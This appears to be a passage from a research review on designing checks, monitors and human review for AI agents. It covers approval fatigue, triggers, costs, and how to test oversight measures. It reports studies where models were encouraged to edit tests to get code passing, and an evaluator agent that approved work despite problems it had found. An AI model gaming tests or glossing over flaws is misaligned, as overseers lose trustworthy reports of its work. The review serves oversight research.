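The second group contained only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive (p = 0.046). The study's totals also imply one more success after a failed test than these two counts include, which could matter in groups this small. Overall, participants did about equally well whether the silent error came before or after the failed test in its round (39% and 40%). But that comparison is crude, because everyone in the second round had already seen a failure in the first.

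People also did better in the second round, fixing 51% of the silent errors, up from 28% in the first. After the first round, they learned which of their solutions were wrong. They didn't check more often in the second, but they recognised more of the errors. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and so may a suspicion that the tasks contained traps, which one participant mentioned.

### The case for deliberate friction

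If attention fades after a single success, a system that almost never interrupts users could leave them unprepared for the rare decision that matters. Mitchell and colleagues make this argument in an August 2026 position paper, saying that people who rely on automation lose practice at the work and lose track of what the system is doing, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". If developers then train agents on users' approvals, careless approvals could reward agents for producing work that is easy to approve without checking.

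They therefore want some steps to require more thought. A reviewer might have to write down a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or choose between several options instead of accepting or refusing one. At an important moment, the software might display the question "What evidence would change your mind?" Organisations could also schedule breaks and have people regularly do the work without AI.

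Mitchell and colleagues count approval fatigue among the problems, and they also recommend automatic checks and reviewing related changes together. They do not defend asking about every action, but they disagree with developers who think every interruption should be removed. *Looks Fine to Me* gives their position some support, because its participants usually made an effort to check but needed help to see what a passing test had not covered.

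The paper does not test its proposals, and it acknowledges early evidence that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. If users can switch the checks off, as many already do, this dislike could make the checks useless. Friction can also do harm even when it works. The nearly hard stop for warfarin prescriptions delayed needed treatment.

One proposal is to test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many they catch. The organisation can then arrange a break or more training for reviewers who miss them. Anthropic's experiment with the 1,053 testers similarly used a planted command to tell careful reviewers from careless ones, since the 97% approval rate could have come from either.

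## How should checks on an agent be designed?

A check on an agent works best when it targets a known failure and gives the agent information it lacks. Running the same check on every task makes sense when a missed failure would do serious damage, when no trigger can detect the failures, or when the check doesn't harm sound work. Much of the evidence for these principles comes from small experiments in 2026, so a developer should test any check before relying on it.

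### How far the medical comparison goes

Medical research is a good guide to how people will review agents. Many drug alerts and approval prompts need no action, so doctors end up dismissing nearly all of the alerts and programmers end up approving nearly all of the prompts. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings for chatbot users, cites research in which people also paid less and less attention to repeated security warnings.

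A programmer reviewing an agent's command is in some ways in a worse position than a doctor reviewing an alert about an order. The doctor wrote the order, usually knows the patient, and sees the alert because a rule matched something in the record. The programmer didn't write the command, and the prompt may appear only because commands of that type need permission. But a programmer can often restore a deleted file from a copy, while a doctor can't take back a dose.

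The comparison fits models less well because a model does not tire as a person does, and an agent starting a new task usually has no record of the checks on the last one. Within a task, however, each message stays in the context the model uses for its later steps, and its effect can depend on when it arrives.

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, measured how a message's effect on a model varied with the share of tests its code was passing. They gave Qwen3.5 Flash programming problems, some of which had contradictory tests. After each failed submission, software randomly sent the model either a neutral note or encouragement to break the rules by editing the tests. When fewer than half the tests were passing, the encouragement hardly changed how often the model broke the rules (0.3 percentage points). When at least 80% were passing, it raised the rate by 5.7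 points.

Making alerts more informative, the usual remedy for alert fatigue, can also backfire with a model. Vasudev and colleagues replaced their critic's standard warning with an explanation, written by the agent's own model, of what might be wrong. On HotPotQA, this raised Qwen-3-8B's score from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached without warnings. It lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score from 36.7% to 24.7%.

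The parallel with double checks is closer because it doesn't depend on fatigue. An agent that rechecks its own work is like a nurse who does a double check after hearing a colleague's answer.

### Name the failure

Before adding a check, a developer should be able to describe what goes wrong, what sign comes before it, and what the agent should do instead. Agarwal and Jain recorded all three for each of their rules. If a rule doesn't help, this record shows whether the risky situation never arose, the agent ignored the advice, or the agent followed it and failed anyway.

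The rule for servers that have to stay running also worked with the other two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna. On seven server tasks, with three attempts at each, Sol passed 19 of 21 with the rule and 7 without it, while Luna passed 19 with it and 11 without. The rule targeted five of the seven tasks, so a more varied set would show a smaller gain.

A developer who doesn't know which actions need a check can find out by experiment. Sawarni and colleagues adapted a design from health research in which software randomizes, many times for each person, whether to send a prompt. They randomized whether each of an agent's tool calls went to a reviewer. The agent used GPT-5 nano, a small model, to operate a simulated phone, and the reviewer was the stronger GPT-6 Luna.

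Reviewing a call that dealt with time or calculations raised the agent's score by an average of 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. Within that group, reviewing calls to the tool that turns a date and time into a timestamp raised it by 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 12.6). The researchers compared 49 overlapping groups of calls without correcting for the number of comparisons, so they recommend confirming such a result in a separate trial.

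The main weakness of this principle is that it covers only failures that someone has already seen or thought of. Writing the rules also takes expert judgement, and Agarwal and Jain did not record how many hours they spent writing theirs.

### Trigger on evidence that a check will help

A high risk of failure is not enough reason to intervene, as the experiments by Zhang and colleagues showed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defines the advantage of intervening as

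expected value if someone intervenes − expected value if the agent continues

Two agents can be equally likely to fail but differ greatly in how much they benefit from a check before acting. An agent that opens the wrong file can usually close it again, but one that emails the wrong person can't take the message back.

Good triggers for checks use events that software can observe, such as a failed test or suspicion that builds up over several steps. An agent's stated confidence is a poor trigger. When Li and colleagues asked Gemma-4-31B how confident it was, it reported complete confidence at 86% of its steps. A monitor that relied on these reports gained at most about a third as much on AppWorld as the researchers' full monitor.

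Even an accurate trigger may fire too late. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested alarms that score each token a model writes. Requiring 16 or 64 suspicious tokens in a row filtered out isolated false alarms, which allowed a more sensitive threshold. The alarms then flagged more of the text before a failure, but the first alarm came no earlier. If an action can't be undone, the check has to come before it, whether or not an alarm has fired.

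### Tell the agent something it does not know

Neither a pause alone nor general advice to verify helped the agents that Agarwal and Jain tested. New facts are more likely to help. In another experiment by Sawarni and colleagues, GPT-5 nano handled requests from simulated customers of an online shop. A stronger model acted as the reviewer and could approve a tool call, replace it, or ask the customer for more information. The researchers tried nine policies, each reviewing every call of one type and no others. All nine had a higher estimated success rate than no review, though some of the gain may come from the stronger model doing part of the work.

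In a March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic describes a separate evaluator that clicked through an app as a user would and reported bugs to the agent building it. Before each stage, the two agents agreed on what the finished work had to do, and one stage had 27 criteria. At first, the evaluator would find a real problem, decide it didn't matter and approve the work. Correcting this took several rounds of changes to its prompt, but that was still easier than making the building agent critical of its own work. The post is one engineer's account of a few projects. In its main example, the full system cost over 20 times as much as a single agent.

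A specific check can also be wrong. In one case from *VerifierBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to check the work of a banking agent. The program rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted actions left out a harmless query about past disputes. Astra had tested the program but had never confirmed that it would accept a complete, correct solution. Every automatic check should be shown to accept such a solution before it can block anything.

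Asking a model whether its check is sound is no substitute for verifying it. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), models judged which rules for a credit agent an automatic verifier could check, and every model tended to classify too many as checkable. The size of the error is uncertain because the estimate is based on only 24 rules.

The message also has to reach someone who can use it. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* describes a classic framework for hospital alerts that includes choosing the right recipient, moment and format. For agents, this would mean reporting a failed test to the agent and asking the user what they wanted.

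### Observe silently where nothing has to stop

Hospitals can test a new alert in silent mode, where the software records when the alert would have appeared but doesn't show it. According to *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, these records show how often the alert would fire and how accurate it would be, which helps staff decide whether to introduce it. A developer can test a trigger the same way without risking any work. This measures the trigger's sensitivity and false-trigger rate, but it can't measure recovery or disruption because nobody acts on the alert.

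Some checks never need to interrupt the agent. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) describes a way to check an agent's log against rules such as "every valid invoice must eventually be paid". A language model labels the events in the log, and a program based on formal logic determines whether they satisfy the rule. Even small models used this way matched or beat leading models that judged the whole log without such a program. The program can also run during a task and intervene when it predicts a violation, which reduced violations while largely preserving the agents' performance.

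Silent observation can't prevent the first failure, and it achieves nothing if no one reads the results. It suits mistakes that someone can correct afterwards.

### Limit the harm and retire old checks

A developer can set a harm budget, as Li and colleagues did, but it can't guarantee how many sound runs the check will disturb. A simpler safeguard is to limit how often a check can fire on one task. In Li and colleagues' tests with Gemma on AppWorld, the first intervention alone achieved at least 70% of the largest gain that any successful method reached with up to five interventions.

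Another option is to leave the agent alone at the start. When Vasudev and colleagues allowed interventions only after the fifth step, Qwen-3-8B scored 53% on HotPotQA. That was slightly better than with the critic at its usual threshold but still four points below its score without the critic, so limiting when a check can intervene can reduce its harm without making it worthwhile.

Checks also go out of date as models improve. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish too early when it seemed to be nearing its context limit, so Anthropic's software restarted the agent with a summary of its work. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have this problem, so Anthropic could drop the restarts. With Opus 4.6, the separate evaluator became unnecessary on work the model could do reliably alone, though it still helped on harder parts.

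Anthropic's engineer first tried removing many components at once, but performance fell and it was hard to tell which had mattered. Removing one at a time worked better. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a useful practice at one hospital organisation, where anyone who proposes a new alert has to report on its value within three months of its introduction.

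Retiring checks is risky because rare disasters leave little evidence. If a perfectly reliable check has caught nothing in 300 tasks, the failure it guards against could still plausibly occur in 1% of them. A check against a catastrophe should therefore stay until there is a better reason to remove it than that it has caught nothing so far.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and, without review, would fail on 10% of them. A review would repair 40% of the failures (r) and spoil 5% of the successes (d). The developer can review every task or only those that set off a trigger, which fires on 70% of the failures and 10% of the successes. For simplicity, r and d are the same on the tasks where the trigger fires.

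| | Review every task | Review when triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 1,000 | 160 |
| Failures recovered | 40 | 28 |
| Successes spoiled | 45 | 4.5 |
| Net change in successes | −5 | +23.5 |
| Net value if each recovery is worth 20 successes | 755 | 555.5 |

If all tasks matter equally, the blanket check does slightly more harm than good, and the trigger is clearly better. If each recovered failure is worth 20 ordinary successes, the blanket check is better, because its 12 extra recoveries are worth far more than the 40.5 extra successes it spoils.

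The choice changes when a recovery is worth about 3.4 successes. In general, with s for the trigger's sensitivity, f for its false-trigger rate and p for the failure rate, the blanket check is better when the value of a recovery exceeds

(1 − p)·d·(1 − f) / (p·r·(1 − s))

This calculation treats a spoiled success as an ordinary loss, but a review might itself cause a disaster. If each of the 45 spoiled tasks ended in a failure as severe as the ones the review prevents, the blanket check would have a net value of −100 and the triggered check would have a net value of 470. Before using severity to justify a blanket check, a developer therefore needs to know how the check fails, such as whether it delays a payment or leads the agent to send it twice.

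### When to check everything

A uniform check is most justified for actions that are irreversible or could be catastrophic, such as deleting the only copy of a database. The check can apply to every such action without applying to the agent's other actions.

A uniform check also makes sense when the trigger is weak. If the trigger in the example caught only 30% of failures, reviewing every task would be better once a recovery was worth more than about 1.4 successes. A weak trigger may be why a single message in every run did nearly as well as a selective monitor for Qwen on ALFWorld.

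A check that uses few resources and does not disturb sound work can run every time. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a checker that examines an agent's commands before they run. It checks that the syntax is valid, that the named program exists and that the program accepts the chosen options. Across 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones.

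The first two of these checks caught half of all errors with no false alarms. Every false alarm came from the check on options, which relies on each program's often incomplete help text. A developer could run the first two on every command and let the third abstain when it lacks information. When Althoubi's program could abstain, it caught about the same share of errors and its false alarms fell to 7.0%.

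Having a person review everything is rarely this harmless, because reviewers have limited capacity. In the example, the blanket check's advantage depends on reviewers doing 1,000 reviews as well as they would do 160. If the extra work reduced the share of failures they repaired from 40% to about 30%, the advantage would disappear, even if each recovery were worth 20 successes.

### Would an agent stop checking?

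Without blanket instructions, an agent left to decide when to check itself may stop checking. The small model in Mirzaei's arithmetic test, for example, never retried its answers.

By contrast, the ten recent agents tested on command-line tasks in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* almost always checked their finished solutions, each at least 98% of the time. They ran in simple software whose standard prompt did not tell them to verify or run tests. A check counted only if the agent obtained outside evidence, for example by running its program, and not if it simply declared that the work looked right. These tasks are easy to test, however, so agents may check less when they write reports or plan trips.

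The stronger agents were worse at detecting their own errors but much better at fixing the ones they detected. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected between 49% and 58% of their wrong solutions, while the six Qwen models detected between 63% and 72%. Stronger agents probably make fewer obvious mistakes, so their remaining errors are harder to find.

A developer can have the surrounding software determine whether a check is needed, rather than rely on the agent's judgement or tell it to verify everything. The software can reject finished work until it finds a record of a relevant test, and send no prompt if the record is already there. Agarwal and Jain's server rule works this way.

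Agents can also be trained to check their work. In the same research on command-line agents, a stronger model took over after a weaker one had produced a complete solution, and showed how to check and repair it. Training three Qwen3.5 models on the successful examples raised their success rates by 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points, with no instruction to verify in the prompt.

### How to test a check

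A test of a check should start by running the agent without it, at least twice on each task. These runs give the failure rate and show how many results change by chance. The proposed trigger can run during them without interrupting the agent.

The developer can then run the same tasks, in random order, under several conditions:

1. No check.
2. The proposed check.
3. A sham that interrupts at the same moments with generic text of similar length.
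4. An always-on version of the check.
5. A fresh attempt that may use as many tokens as the check does.

The always-on version should use the same wording as the triggered one where possible, so that only the timing differs. If the check blocks actions, the sham may need to be gentler. Agarwal and Jain's sham gave advice instead of blocking, because repeated blocks without a useful reason could have left the agent stuck.

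Tests of a check should include some tasks that don't need it, to reveal whether it harms sound work. These tasks should be about as hard as the others, but in Agarwal and Jain's experiment they were easier. Unfinished tasks should count as failures, and repeated attempts at one task should not count as independent evidence.

A pilot of 50 tasks can reveal a very harmful check, but it's too small to choose between checks with similar results. In the worked example, 50 tasks would include about five failures. The blanket check would recover two of them and spoil about two successes, while the triggered check would recover one or two and probably spoil none. Adding hard tasks improves the estimate of r, and adding routine ones improves the estimate of d. The developer can then weight the results to match the agent's real mix of work. Vasudev and colleagues warn that estimates from one kind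 of work, such as answering questions, probably won't apply to another, such as programming.

For an agent that makes many tool calls, randomising review at each call can save a lot of testing. Sawarni and colleagues used 2,280 randomised runs to estimate the effects of all nine review policies in the online shop. They then tested each policy directly with 456 new runs, and eight of the nine results fell within the predicted ranges. The method is less useful for rare actions because the estimates become very imprecise. Its predictions for whole policies also depend on statistical assumptions that may not hold elsewhere.

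The developer should repeat the test whenever the agent's model changes. In the online shop, reviewing calls that only looked up information helped GPT-5 nano. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the same reviews had an average effect close to zero, although reviewing its requests for account details still helped.
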